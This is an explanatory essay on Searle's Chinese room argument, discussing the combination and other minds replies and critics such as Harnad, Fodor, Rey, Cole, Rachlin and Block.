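# The Combination, Other Minds and Many Mansions Replies to the Chinese Room

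## The Chinese room and the replies Searle answered in 1980

The Chinese room is a thought experiment about computers and understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the American philosopher John Searle (1980) described a man who knows no Chinese but follows English rules for matching one shape with another, and so writes Chinese answers that pass for a native speaker's. The man understands nothing of what he writes. Searle argued that a computer running a program has nothing this man lacks, so no computer understands anything merely because it runs a program. He had tried the example on researchers in artificial intelligence before he published it, and in the article he answered six of their replies. Three of the six, which he called the combination, other minds and many mansions replies, are hard to understand without knowing the thought experiment, the thesis he aimed it at, and his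 earlier answers to the systems, robot and brain simulator replies.

### Strong AI and a program that answers questions about stories

Searle distinguishes two views of what computers have to do with minds. According to weak AI, the computer is a tool for studying the mind that lets psychologists state and test their hypotheses more precisely. Searle accepts this view. According to strong AI, a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states, and the program therefore explains how people do so too. Later in the article, he states the strong AI thesis more sharply, as the claim that running the right program, with the right input and output, is sufficient for having a mind and is what having a mind consists in.

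It is fair to ask whether anybody held this position. Stevan Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, complained that Searle had named a position "that no one was quite ready to own". Harnad, who edited the journal that published Searle's article, thought the real target was computationalism, the theory that mental states are computational states and stay the same whatever hardware runs the computation. Many people did hold that theory. Searle pointed to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, who had written that the cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same as human cognition.

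Searle's example came from Roger Schank's group at Yale, which had written programs to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, people say no, although the story never mentions it, because they know how restaurants work. Schank's program could give the same answer because it stored an outline of what normally happens in a restaurant, which the group called a script. (The program was the Script Applier Mechanism, or SAM, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*.) Searle adds in a note that he is not saying Schank is committed to the strong claims. He also says that the argument doesn't depend on the details of the program and applies equally to any computer simulation of a mental process.

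### Inside the room

Searle suggests that one way to test a theory of how all minds work is to ask what it would be like if one's own mind worked that way. So he imagines carrying out a program like Schank's by hand.

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He cannot read or speak Chinese and is not even confident that he could tell it from Japanese or meaningless squiggles. He then receives a second batch of Chinese, along with rules in English for correlating it with the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, telling him which Chinese symbols to hand back when he meets symbols of certain shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers and the English rules the program. In time he becomes so good at following the rules, and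 the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody who reads his answers can tell them from those of a native speaker.

Searle then adds that the people outside also give him stories and questions in English, a detail that summaries often omit. He answers these as well. To a reader outside, his answers in the two languages are equally good, but he knows what the English sentences mean and handles the Chinese ones only as shapes. The example therefore compares answering with and without understanding in the same person.

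Here, "formal" means that the man can identify the symbols entirely by their shapes. A formal program is therefore a set of rules that pick out symbols by shape alone, regardless of what the symbols mean or which machine carries out the rules.

Searle draws two conclusions, the first more confidently than the second. He is certain that the machine does not understand. The man has everything that a program could give him and understands nothing, so Schank's computer, which has no more than the man has, understands nothing either. Searle is more careful about the claim that the program explains human understanding. The program runs in the room without producing understanding, so it cannot be a sufficient explanation. It might still be part of what goes on when people understand English. Searle grants that he has not demonstrated otherwise, and says only that nobody has given the slightest reason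 to believe it.

Searle also tries to prevent a dispute over the word "understanding". Critics had told him that understanding comes in degrees and kinds, and that whether a person understands is sometimes a matter for decision. He agrees, and says that he himself understands English well, French less well and German less again. But he relies only on clear cases of understanding and of its absence. He understands no Chinese, and his car and adding machine understand nothing. He thinks people are speaking metaphorically when they say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, and that the metaphor comes naturally because tools serve their makers' purposes. If the defenders of AI meant no more than that, he would have no disagreement with them.

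Searle's more general term for what the room lacks is intentionality, the property certain mental states have of being about something. The belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a desire for a hamburger is about a hamburger. Undirected anxiety is about nothing in particular, so it lacks intentionality. Intending to do something is only one example of intentionality.

### The argument in three lines

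The short version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* runs roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so critics have to go after the premises, or after what Searle builds on them.

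The argument depends heavily on the word "anything" in the first premise. Harnad explains why a defender of strong AI can't dispute that word by objecting that a man with a rulebook is the wrong sort of thing to run the program on. The objection assumes that hardware matters, which computationalists deny. They hold that two physical systems that run the same program are in the same computational state, whatever their hardware. If mental states just are computational states, the two systems also have the same mental states, so a single system that runs the program without understanding is enough to refute the theory.

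The second premise assumes that a person can run a computer program. Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, had already written a chess program for what he called a paper machine, a set of plain-language instructions that a person carries out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the operator does not need to know chess, or even that the symbols on the paper are chess moves. A real conversation program would be far too long for anyone to work through by hand. Harnad dismisses this as no problem in principle, which seems right, because strong AI is a claim about which program runs, regardless of speed.

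The weaker spot, to my mind's eye of most critics, is the step from the man to everything else.

The man can report that he does not understand Chinese. But according to strong AI, whatever runs the program comes to understand, and it is not obvious that this is the man. Schank's own group was unsettled about what does the understanding. The title of a 1978 paper credited the computer with understanding, while the text credited the program.

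Searle still accepts that machines can think. He regards human beings as machines that think because of what he calls the causal powers of their brains.

### The systems, robot and brain simulator replies

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and symbols, do every step in his head and work outdoors. He would still understand no Chinese, even though the system would contain nothing outside him. Searle adds that if input, output and a program in between were enough for understanding, a stomach would understand too, since under some description it also processes information.

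The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block have disputed Searle's argument about memorizing the rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think the man would not become the system. His head would hold something closer to two persons, and the English speaker's ignorance would not settle what the Chinese speaker understands. Searle had already answered an early form of this idea by saying that the supposed Chinese half knows only that one squiggle follows another, whereas the English half knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. This assumes that the man's description of the Chinese half is correct, which is the point in dispute. Searle's stronger response is to ask what reason there is, apart from the good answers, to believe in a second understander.

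According to the robot reply, a computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs would connect its symbols to the things they stand for, and so would really understand. Searle first observes that anyone who makes this reply concedes that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols by their shape. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes as before.

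Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who had done much to develop the computational theory of mind, granted in 1980 that running the brain's program is not sufficient for having beliefs. He objected that Searle had shown only that a little man in the head is the wrong link between symbols and the world, and that some other link might work. The objection is a good defense of thinking robots, but it doesn't support strong AI as Searle defines it, because on Fodor's account beliefs require such a link as well as the program.

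In the brain simulator reply, the program simulates, synapse by synapse, the neuron firings in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading the story and answering the questions, instead of using information about restaurants. The reply holds that if this machine does not understand, neither does the Chinese speaker. Searle finds this an odd proposal from a believer in strong AI, since the attraction of the thesis was that one could study the mind without studying the brain. In his answer, the man operates an elaborate set of water pipes instead of manipulating symbols. He opens and closes valves as his English instructions direct, each connection corresponds to a synapse, and Chinese answers come out at the far end. Neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. Searle says the simulation copies the formal structure of the firings but leaves out the brain's ability to produce mental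 states.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle relies on different evidence here. In the original room, the man could tell from introspection that he didn't understand Chinese. With the pipes, Searle relies mainly on the intuition that waterworks are not the kind of thing that understands. Many people share that intuition, but someone who thinks a brain simulation would understand has little reason to trust it. Searle also repeats that the man could work through the whole pipe system in his imagination, but this raises the same dispute as his earlier argument about memorizing the system.

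### The six replies in order

The article reached the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 1979 through Zenon Pylyshyn, one of its associate editors. Harnad recalls that he read it quickly and was not impressed. But the referees liked it, and the journal circulated it to a hundred potential commentators. It was published in 1980 with 27 commentaries and a response from Searle, and became the most influential article of its kind that the journal had run. Most of those who wrote about it thought the argument was wrong. The computer scientist Pat Hayes even defined cognitive science as the continuing effort to show that it was false.

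The six replies in the article itself are older than those commentaries. Searle had collected them in conversation, and he labels each with the place it came from:

1. The systems reply (Berkeley): the whole system understands, even if the man does not.
2. The robot reply (Yale): a computer that controls a body with senses would understand.
3. The brain simulator reply (Berkeley and MIT): a program that copies the firing of a Chinese speaker's neurons would understand.
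4. The combination reply (Berkeley and Stanford): a robot with a simulated brain, taken as one system, would have intentionality.
5. The other minds reply (Yale): people judge one another by behavior, so a computer that passes the same tests, such as Turing's test of typed conversation, deserves the same verdict.
6. The many mansions reply (Berkeley): future machines could have whatever causal processes understanding requires.

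Searle attributes the systems reply to Berkeley, though some later accounts attribute it to Yale, where Schank worked. He treats the combination reply as a continuation of the three before it and answers it at some length. He gives the other minds and many mansions replies about a paragraph each. He includes them because they come up so often, and says they "really miss the point".

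## The combination reply and the humanlike robot

The combination reply joins the systems, robot and brain simulator replies in a single machine. Its defenders describe a robot with a brain-shaped computer in its skull. The computer runs a program that simulates all the synapses of a human brain, and the robot behaves exactly as a human being would. The defenders also want people to judge the robot as one system, instead of looking for understanding in the computer alone. The reasoning goes as follows:

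1. The three replies may fail separately and still succeed together.
2. The robot has everything that the three replies ask for.
3. Anyone who met such a robot would have to credit it with intentionality.
4. So the Chinese room does not refute strong AI.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a brain normally gets its input from sense organs, so most people who defend the brain simulator reply probably already have something like this robot in mind.

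### Can three failed replies succeed together?

The first premise is true. A spark, fuel and oxygen can start a fire together, though none of them can alone. The replies could combine in the same way because each contributes something different. The body connects the symbols to the things they stand for, and the simulated synapses give the processing the same structure as in a brain that understands Chinese. And according to the systems reply, the whole may understand even if no part does. Searle therefore can't refute the combination just by saying that he has already answered each reply separately.

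Searle begins by agreeing entirely that people would find it rational to credit the robot with intentionality. He then says that only the robot's appearance and behavior matter to this judgment. People would make it without knowing that the robot's computer copied the structure of a human brain. He objects that whatever persuades people here is no evidence for strong AI. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up his answer as "zero times three is naught", but that is not his argument. It would be a poor one, since it assumes that the parts never interact, and Searle would have no reason to grant that people's judgment seems rational to them if he thought the three replies added up to nothing.

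The encyclopedia goes on to report this argument, and its gloss has some basis. When Searle says at one point that the larger system has no intentionality either, "for the reasons stated earlier", he is relying on his answer to the systems reply.

Strong AI requires the "right input and output" as well as the program. If that phrase means strings of symbols, anyone who insists on cameras and limbs has conceded that the program is not enough. If it includes cameras and limbs, the robot is the best case strong AI could hope for. When Searle answered the robot reply, he complained that it made such a concession. He doesn't repeat the complaint here, and his answer is meant to work on either reading.

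### Searle's answer

Searle says that if the robot looked and behaved enough like a person, and people knew nothing more about it, they would suppose that mental states like their own caused its behavior and that some mechanism inside it could produce such states. He calls this hypothesis "rational and indeed irresistible", but thinks people should hold it only until they have a reason not to.

This reasoning doesn't depend on the program. People infer a likely cause from the behavior they see, and they would make the same inference about a robot full of clockwork. So even if the inference is good, it doesn't support the claim that running a program produces mental states.

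Searle then argues that learning about the program would be a defeater, meaning information that removes the support evidence gave to a conclusion. People would not attribute mental states to the robot, he says, if they could explain its behavior without them, especially if they knew that it ran a formal program. He returns to an example from his answer to the robot reply, in which a man inside the robot matches symbols without knowing that they have anything to do with a robot. Anyone who learned about the man would regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". The man has a mind, but he has none of the mental states that the robot seemed to have. He doesn't see what is in front of the robot's eyes, intend to move its arm, or understand its conversations with people.

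A defeater like this takes away a reason for believing something without showing that the belief is false. Searle at first says only that the hypothesis of a mind in the dummy is now "unwarranted and unnecessary". But he also says that the robot and the larger system have no intentionality, a stronger claim that the defeater alone doesn't establish.

Searle contrasts the robot with apes, monkeys and dogs. He thinks people naturally attribute mental states to these animals because they can't otherwise make sense of the animals' behavior, and because they can see that the animals are made of similar stuff to themselves, with eyes, a nose and skin. People would start with similar assumptions about the robot. But the program explains the robot's behavior, and would explain it equally well whatever the robot was made of, so neither reason would apply once people discovered the program.

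Searle's comparison between dogs and robots is open to doubt. A nose and skin are weak evidence about what happens in a nervous system, and a manufacturer could give a robot both. People may also need to attribute mental states to a dog to make sense of its behavior only because they know so little about dogs' brains. If biologists someday explained that behavior neuron by neuron, Searle could rely only on the fact that dogs are made of similar material to humans, which helps him only if that material is what produces mental states.

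It is also doubtful that people would react as Searle predicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the case of someone who discovers that their spouse of many years is a silicon android. It also mentions a television episode, cited by the psychologist Steven Pinker, in which the main character knowingly begins a romance with an android. Searle could call this character irrational, but then his argument is about what people ought to conclude, and he needs to explain why knowing about the program should change their minds.

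### The defeater in numbers

To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose an observer who has not yet seen the robot do anything thinks there is a 10% chance that it understands language. The observer also thinks the robot has a 90% chance of behaving in a fully humanlike way if it understands, and a 0.1% chance if it doesn't.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, tells the observer to multiply the initial odds by the ratio of those two chances:

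- The initial odds of understanding are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9.
- The ratio is 0.9 / 0.001 = 900.
- The new odds are 900 to 9, or 100 to 1, which is a probability of about 99%.

The observer then opens the robot and finds a program that would produce the same behavior whether or not the robot understood anything. The chance of humanlike behavior is now 90% either way, so the ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, and the behavior no longer favors either hypothesis. The odds return to 1 to 9, or a probability of 10%.

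The probability has only returned to its starting point of 10%. To conclude, as Searle does, that the robot has no intentionality at all, the observer would need a separate argument that programs do not produce understanding.

The example also assumes that finding the program has no direct effect on the initial 10% probability. A believer in strong AI would reject this assumption, because if running the right program is sufficient for understanding, finding that program in the robot should raise the probability to 100%. It would also make no sense to ask how likely the behavior is when the program runs without understanding, because the program could never run without it.

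So the defeater works only for people who already accept that the program could run without producing understanding. Searle thinks the original Chinese room showed that it could. But critics who think the man's ignorance leaves open whether the whole system understands will say the same about the robot, and the new example gives them no reason to change their minds.

### Would neuroscience be a defeater too?

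The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in 2002 that one could turn Searle's argument around to show that human brains understand nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasoned that the brain works by manipulating neurotransmitter concentrations and by other mechanisms that are meaningless in themselves. Kurzweil also imagined a hundred trillion people simulating a brain that knows Chinese. He thought this system would certainly know Chinese, and that nobody could rule out its being conscious.

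Kurzweil was criticizing Searle's answer to the brain simulator reply, but his reversal is a bigger problem for the defeater. Suppose neuroscientists could trace everything a Chinese speaker says, from the sound waves that reach her ears through the firing of her neurons to the movements of her tongue, without needing the word "understanding". They could then account for her behavior without assuming that she had mental states. By Searle's reasoning, they should stop crediting her with any. This is absurd, so his rule can't be right as it stands.

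Searle could reply that the neuroscientists' account is compatible with the claim that the woman understands Chinese, because the brain processes they describe cause her to understand it. He takes it to be an empirical fact that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality. Similarly, an engineer who explains a steam engine by the motion of molecules has not shown that the steam isn't hot. Searle could therefore amend his rule to say that an explanation of behavior is a defeater only if the process it describes could take place without understanding.

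This is a better rule, but defenders of strong AI can use it too. They will say that running the right program always produces understanding, so finding that program in the robot is no more reason to deny that the robot understands than finding neurons in a person is to deny that the person does.

The difference between the two positions is then the evidence about brains and programs. People know from their own case that they understand things, and everything known about the brain suggests that it is responsible. For programs, Searle offers the man in the room, who runs one and doesn't understand. Nobody has produced a matching example of a normally working brain without understanding. That favors Searle, but only if nothing in the room understands while the man runs the program.

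In *What's really going on in Searle's “Chinese room”*, the philosopher Georges Rey (1986) combined the systems reply with the robot reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that Turing's test of typed conversation was an insufficient test of understanding, and that Searle's isolated room was not functionally equivalent to a real Chinese speaker, who perceives things and acts on them. He regarded the man as merely the system's central processor, but thought it reasonable to credit a complete robot with intentionality.

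In 2002 Rey returned to the subject to defend functionalism, the view that what a mental state does makes it the state it is, whatever it is made of. He complained that Searle treated functionalists as if they looked only at behavior, when they also care about how a system produces it. He sketched a "modest mind" that perceives its surroundings, draws inferences, makes decisions based on its goals and its representation of the world, and converts natural language into internal representations and back. Rey argued that to explain what this system did, we would have to attribute to it the same states we attribute to a normal Chinese speaker.

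If this is right, the program doesn't make mental states unnecessary, because a good explanation of how it works already includes beliefs and goals. Searle would answer that the man could carry out all the "inferences" and "decisions" by matching shapes. He holds that any intentionality a computer appears to have is only in the minds of the people who program and use it. Rey gives a good reason for describing the robot in mental terms, but Searle can accept that the description is useful and still deny that it is literally true.

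### The man inside the robot

What the man inside the robot understands is also a questionable test of what the robot understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which someone asks the robot in Chinese what it sees. The robot might answer "My old friend Shakey", while Searle, reached by telephone inside it and asked the same question in English, would complain about seeing the same four walls. If the giant robot smashed up much of Tokyo, Searle would not be guilty, since he would be working through his notebooks with no idea of what was happening. The encyclopedia treats such differences as evidence of two distinct responders. Searle could reply that the dispute is about whether answers like the robot's are evidence of understanding at all. But if the man is only a component of the robot, it is hard to see why his ignorance should be strong evidence that the robot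 doesn't understand.

In his 1980 commentary, Jerry Fodor objected that a little man is merely the wrong link between symbols and the world. This objection also applies to the humanlike robot, because Searle puts a man where the original design has only wiring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right links were. But he thought there was considerable evidence that mental processes involve manipulating symbols, and that Searle had offered no alternative explanation.

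Searle answered Fodor in the same issue of the journal by supposing that egg foo yung really is causally connected to the Chinese symbol for it. If the man does not learn from this connection what the symbol means, Searle argued, the connection adds nothing. If he does learn it, the connection has produced an intentional state in him, which is more than a symbol and its cause. This argument is persuasive if the man is the one who has to understand the symbol, which Fodor denied.

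By 1991 Fodor had substantially changed his position. He now held that a system runs a program only if its symbols directly cause what happens next, with nobody in between, so the man in the room does not run the program. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism he had received, since it implied that the man fails to carry out the program precisely because he sets out to do so. Searle seems right to demand an argument. Turing's paper machine ran on a human operator, and a computationalist who excludes human operators has to explain why it now matters what carries out the steps.

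Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, raises a difficulty about sensors that does not depend on what counts as running a program. He accepts Searle's argument about typed conversation, because the man can do everything the computer does and report that he understands nothing. But Harnad thinks the argument fails for a robot, and he explains why by asking whether the robot can see.

A robot that behaves as if it sees must have sensors, which convert light into another form of energy or into symbols. To repeat his argument, Searle would have to do everything that goes on inside the robot and still not see. Harnad argues that he can't. If Searle receives only the output of the sensors, he isn't doing everything the robot does, so it isn't surprising that he doesn't see, and the systems reply would be "perfectly correct". If he does the sensors' work himself, by looking at the objects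 in front of the robot, then he sees them.

In Searle's example, the man receives symbols from the robot's receptors but does none of the receptors' work. The fact that he doesn't see what comes into the robot's eyes is therefore no evidence that the robot doesn't see it.

Searle might have the man do the sensors' work without seeing the objects, by looking through a narrow tube at one tiny patch of the scene at a time and writing down its brightness. The man would see light, but he might never discover that it came from a friend's face. Harnad could answer that someone who sees patches of light is already seeing, whereas the man in the original room understood no Chinese at all. Still, the robot is supposed to see a friend, and the man with the tube doesn't, so Harnad's dilemma is slightly weaker than he presents it.

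Even a version without flaws would not vindicate strong AI. A simulated sensor does not convert light into anything, so the robot needs physical equipment as well as a program, and Harnad himself concludes that there is more to mental function than manipulating symbols. He went further in 2012, when, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that even a robot with symbols grounded in the outside world would still lack feeling, such as the feeling of understanding.

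## The other minds reply and behavioral evidence

People experience their own understanding directly but cannot experience anyone else's. The problem of other minds is the question of what justifies believing that other people have minds. As far as anyone else can observe, a neighbor might answer questions, wince and laugh in the usual way while experiencing nothing. Hardly anyone believes this about their neighbors, but it is difficult to say what justifies their confidence.

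The other minds reply turns this problem against Searle. It begins by asking how he knows that other people understand Chinese, or anything else. The argument goes as follows:

1. People's only evidence that others understand is the way those others behave.
2. A computer could in principle pass the same behavioral tests.
3. The same evidence justifies the same conclusion.
4. So anyone who credits other people with understanding must in principle credit such a computer with it too.

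The conclusion requires us to be consistent in attributing minds to people and computers. Someone who doubted every mind except his own could accept all three premises and attribute minds to neither. Searle doesn't doubt that other people have minds, so he has to find a flaw in the argument or show that it doesn't support strong AI.

### Turing's polite convention

The argument is thirty years older than the Chinese room. Turing (1950) began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* by asking whether machines can think. He refused to answer by examining how people commonly use the words "machine" and "think", because that would leave the answer to something like a Gallup poll. Instead, he replaced the question with a test of typed conversation.

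Turing considered the objection that a machine might pass his test without being conscious. He replied that, on this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking. By the same standard, nobody could know that another man thinks without being him, so each person would believe that he thinks and others do not. Turing allowed that this might be the most logical view, though it makes communication difficult. He wrote that instead of arguing about it forever, people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

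Turing's remark is effective against anyone who demands certainty about machines but not about people. However, if people credited one another with thought merely by polite convention, they could do the same for a computer without any reason to believe that it thinks. The reply Searle heard at Yale is more ambitious, because it holds that behavior is how people actually know about other minds.

### Searle's two-part answer

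Searle thinks the reply is worth only a short answer. He says the problem is what he is attributing to other people when he says they have cognitive states, not how he knows that they have them. He argues that he can't be attributing just computational processes and their output, because those can exist without the cognitive state.

Evidence for something is usually different from the thing itself. Smoke may be the only evidence of a fire behind a hill, but a fire does not consist of smoke, and a smoke machine can produce smoke without a fire. Similarly, behavior may be the only evidence people have of understanding without being what understanding consists of. Strong AI is a claim about what having a mind consists of, so a defender could be right about the evidence and still not have established strong AI.

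Searle adds that "it is no answer to this argument to feign anesthesia". He is accusing his critics of pretending to feel nothing, as if they didn't know from their own case that understanding a sentence takes more than producing the right response to it.

Searle then says that cognitive science has to presuppose that minds are real and knowable, just as physics presupposes that physical objects are. A psychologist can study memory without first refuting the skeptic about other minds, as a physicist can weigh a rock without first proving that she isn't dreaming. Earlier in the article, Searle said that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that any theory that denies this is false.

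Presupposing that minds are real and knowable is a reasonable way to set general skepticism aside, but it is less useful for deciding which things have minds. Physicists presuppose that there are physical objects, but they still need evidence that a particular particle exists, and whether a computer understands Chinese is a question of that kind. Defenders of the other minds reply also agree that minds are real and knowable, and they think people know about them through behavior.

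In his short answer, Searle disputes none of the reply's premises. He could hardly deny that a computer might match human behavior, since he stipulated that nobody could tell the room's answers from a native speaker's. He disputes the other two premises elsewhere, when he says that people credit dogs with mental states partly because dogs are made of similar stuff, and that learning that a robot runs a program removes the reason for crediting it with mental states.

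His answer also assumes that the Chinese room argument has already succeeded. The distinction between evidence and what it is evidence for holds either way. But the room was supposed to show that computation and its output can occur without understanding, and a critic who thinks the whole room understands will reject that claim. Searle would say that he has an argument, while the critic only appeals to the Turing test. In answering the systems reply, he had said that whether the test is adequate was one of the points at issue, since the man's English and Chinese answers both pass it but only the English ones come with understanding. This is a fair objection to treating a pass as proof, but a critic can still treat it as good evidence and weigh it against the man's report that he understands no Chinese.

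### The argument from analogy

To attribute minds to people but not to computers, Searle needs grounds that apply only to people. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he argued that behavior justifies belief in other minds only when combined with the knowledge that its causes are relevantly like the causes of one's own behavior. This is a version of the argument from analogy. I have a brain and a mind, other people have similar brains, and similar causes have similar effects, so other people have minds too.

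The philosopher Larry Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the Whirlwind*, rejects this defense of Searle because it generalizes from a single case, which is much too weak a basis for the confidence people have in one another's minds. He also asks how anyone could learn from a single case which feature matters. Even if I knew that my brain was necessary for my mental states, I would not know that having a brain was sufficient. Hauser points out that the man in the Chinese room has a working human brain, yet by Searle's account he doesn't understand Chinese even though he behaves as if he does.

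The objection about a single case is not decisive. A chemist can learn the melting point of a pure compound from one sample, because she has reason to think other samples are the same. People likewise have reason to think they are built alike, since they share a recent ancestry and their brains develop in the same way, so it would be strange if only one of them had a mind. Hauser's other objection is harder to answer, because the chemist knows from many other substances that composition determines melting point, and nobody has a comparable set of minds to examine.

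People were also sure of one another's minds long before they knew what brains were for, which is awkward for Searle. He can reply that they could at least see that others had similar bodies. But a small child who talks to her grandmother on the telephone has only the voice to go on, and she seems entitled to believe that her grandmother understands her.

### Aliens and natural selection

David Cole, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Chinese Room, thinks Searle's reply "may be too short". He reports the objection that people's presuppositions about their own species can't settle the matter, because presuppositions are sometimes false. Suppose a visitor from another planet learned Chinese and held ordinary conversations in it. People would conclude that she understood, based on the same evidence they use with each other. Waiting for a brain scan or a post-mortem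 before deciding would be rude and possibly dangerous. If people presuppose that others have minds because it helps them predict and deal with others, the same reason could apply to a computer.

Steven Pinker cites a science fiction story in which aliens refuse to believe that humans can think after discovering that human heads are full of meat. The aliens are wrong, and people who deny that a machine can think because of what is inside it could be making the same mistake.

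Searle can reply that the visitor's hosts have found no program in her that explains her conversation. He also accepts that Martians might have mental states even though their brains are made of different stuff, and regards this as an empirical question. But it seems reasonable to credit the visitor with understanding before anyone examines her, when her hosts know nothing about what causes her behavior. If so, behavior is considerable evidence of understanding even without any knowledge of similar causes. This counts against Searle's 1992 account, but not against his claim that further discoveries could change the verdict.

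Cole also raises a difficulty about evolution. Philosophers use "zombie" to mean an imaginary creature that looks and behaves exactly like a normal human being but has no consciousness. If understanding requires consciousness, as Searle's later writings suggest, then zombies don't understand anything, but no predator, mate or fellow member of a tribe could tell them from people who do. Natural selection could therefore never have favored real understanding over the imitation, and Cole suspects that there is no real difference between the two. Harnad accepts the point about evolution and concludes that looking for the adaptive value of having a mind is a waste of time. Unlike Cole, he thinks the difference is real, because it matters to the creature that has or lacks the experience.

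The argument shows less than it seems to. Human blood is red because the molecule that carries its oxygen is red, not because selection favored red blood over otherwise identical blood of another color. Understanding might likewise have evolved as part of how brains produce intelligent behavior. Searle thinks that mental states cause behavior, so he can add that creatures with understanding outcompeted creatures that behaved stupidly. They did not also have to outcompete zombies, which may never have existed.

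Cole has a better objection to the idea that what people attribute to each other is a conscious state. Suppose someone always answers questions correctly, but when she is asked for the sum of 5 and 7 and answers "12", she consciously experiences hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If understanding is a conscious state, it is unclear whether she understood the question she answered. Most people would say that she did, or at least would not know what to say, which suggests that the ordinary notion of understanding depends on what a person can do as well as on how it feels. Searle could reply that the case is barely intelligible, since a person who really took the question to be about 10 and 14 would say "24".

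### Interpretation, behavior and the lookup table

Some critics deny that there is any further fact for behavior to be evidence of. The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes the intentional stance, in which one predicts what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the roboticist Hans Moravec similarly thinks it makes sense to attribute intentionality to machines for the same reasons that it makes sense to attribute it to humans. People also attribute to others the ability to make such attributions, and then apply these attributions to themselves. Moravec considers this self-representation central to consciousness, and it does not seem to require a brain.

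Searle had objected to this approach in his answer to the systems reply. If the distinction between the mental and the nonmental depended only on the observer, he wrote, anyone could treat people as nonmental and hurricanes as mental. He quoted the computer scientist John McCarthy as saying that machines as simple as thermostats can have beliefs. Searle thought this view would ruin strong AI as a science of the mind, because such a science was supposed to explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers.

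The remark about hurricanes is unfair to Dennett. Treating a chess player as wanting to win is an excellent way to predict her moves, but treating a hurricane as wanting to reach Florida doesn't improve the forecast. So Dennett does have a standard, which is that the interpretation must improve predictions. But a thermostat meets this standard to a small degree, and Searle is right that most people would take this as a reason to doubt the standard, or at least to doubt that it captures what they mean when they say their children believe something.

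In his 1980 commentary, which he labeled the behaviorist reply from Stony Brook, the psychologist Howard Rachlin agreed with Searle that a mind could never be a computer program, but thought Searle was just as wrong to identify it with the brain. Rachlin held that a mental state is a pattern of behavior. A robot that understood a story would have to laugh and cry in the right places, notice when the story was over, and perhaps act differently later if it found itself in a similar situation. No finite number of tests could make anyone absolutely certain that the robot had understood, but only its later behavior could prove that it had not. Rachlin would still say it had understood if he opened it and found a man translating Chinese, a dog or "a piece of stale cheese".

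Rachlin's position avoids Searle's distinction between evidence and what it is evidence for, since he thinks the behavior is itself the mental state. He accepted that a human brain removed from its body and wired to a computer console could not think, because it could not behave like a person. This is hard to believe, because a patient who is awake but completely paralyzed can follow a conversation at her bedside and may repeat it if she recovers.

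Ned Block's 1981 thought experiment provides the opposite kind of counterexample to Rachlin. Block imagined a machine that holds typed conversations by looking up stored replies. Only finitely many sentences of reasonable length can open a conversation, so the programmers store a sensible reply to each of them, then a sensible reply to everything the interrogator might say next, and so on for as long as the test lasts. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It would pass the Turing test, but Block thought it plainly had no intelligence, because all the intelligence was the programmers'.

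Nobody could build the table. Even if an interrogator had only 1,000 possible remarks at each of 20 turns, it would need about 1,000^20, or 10^60, entries, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. But Rachlin's claim is about what understanding is, so a possible counterexample is enough to refute it. Rachlin could say that real behavior has no fixed end, whereas the table covers only a fixed number of turns, but Block could then imagine a table long enough for a human lifetime.

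Block's machine is less of a problem for the other minds reply, which relies on behavior only as evidence. If no lookup table of the required size can exist, anything that converses well must be doing something more sophisticated than looking up answers. Block concluded that some kinds of mechanism could not be intelligent, not that only one kind could be, so his argument gives Searle no reason to rule out programs in general.

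### Harnad and Hauser on being the other system

Harnad answers the other minds reply more directly. Ordinarily, he says, the only way to check whether another body has a mind would be to be that body. But if computationalism is true, anything running the same program is in the same mental state, so Searle can become the other system by running its program and then report whether he understands Chinese. He still can't tell whether the computer across the room understands Chinese. Harnad grants that it might, just as a stone might. But Searle can say that if the computer does understand, it isn't because of the program.

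The man's report is supposed to outweigh the room's behavior because he has taken the computer's place, whereas the behavior is evidence from outside. This argument still assumes that any understanding the program produced would belong to the man and that he would notice it.

Harnad still gives behavior some weight as evidence. He proposes a Total Turing Test, which a robot passes only if it can do everything people can do in the world, including recognizing and handling objects, in a way that people can't distinguish from how a real person does it. He argues that Searle can't take the place of such a robot because of its sensors. He also argues that people have no grounds for denying the robot the benefit of the doubt, since they judge one another by the same standard.

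Harnad also says that nobody has any evidence that other people have minds. Physicists infer that quarks exist because their theories fail without them, but Harnad thinks a theory of human behavior would predict everything equally well whether or not people had minds, so it doesn't need to assume that they do.

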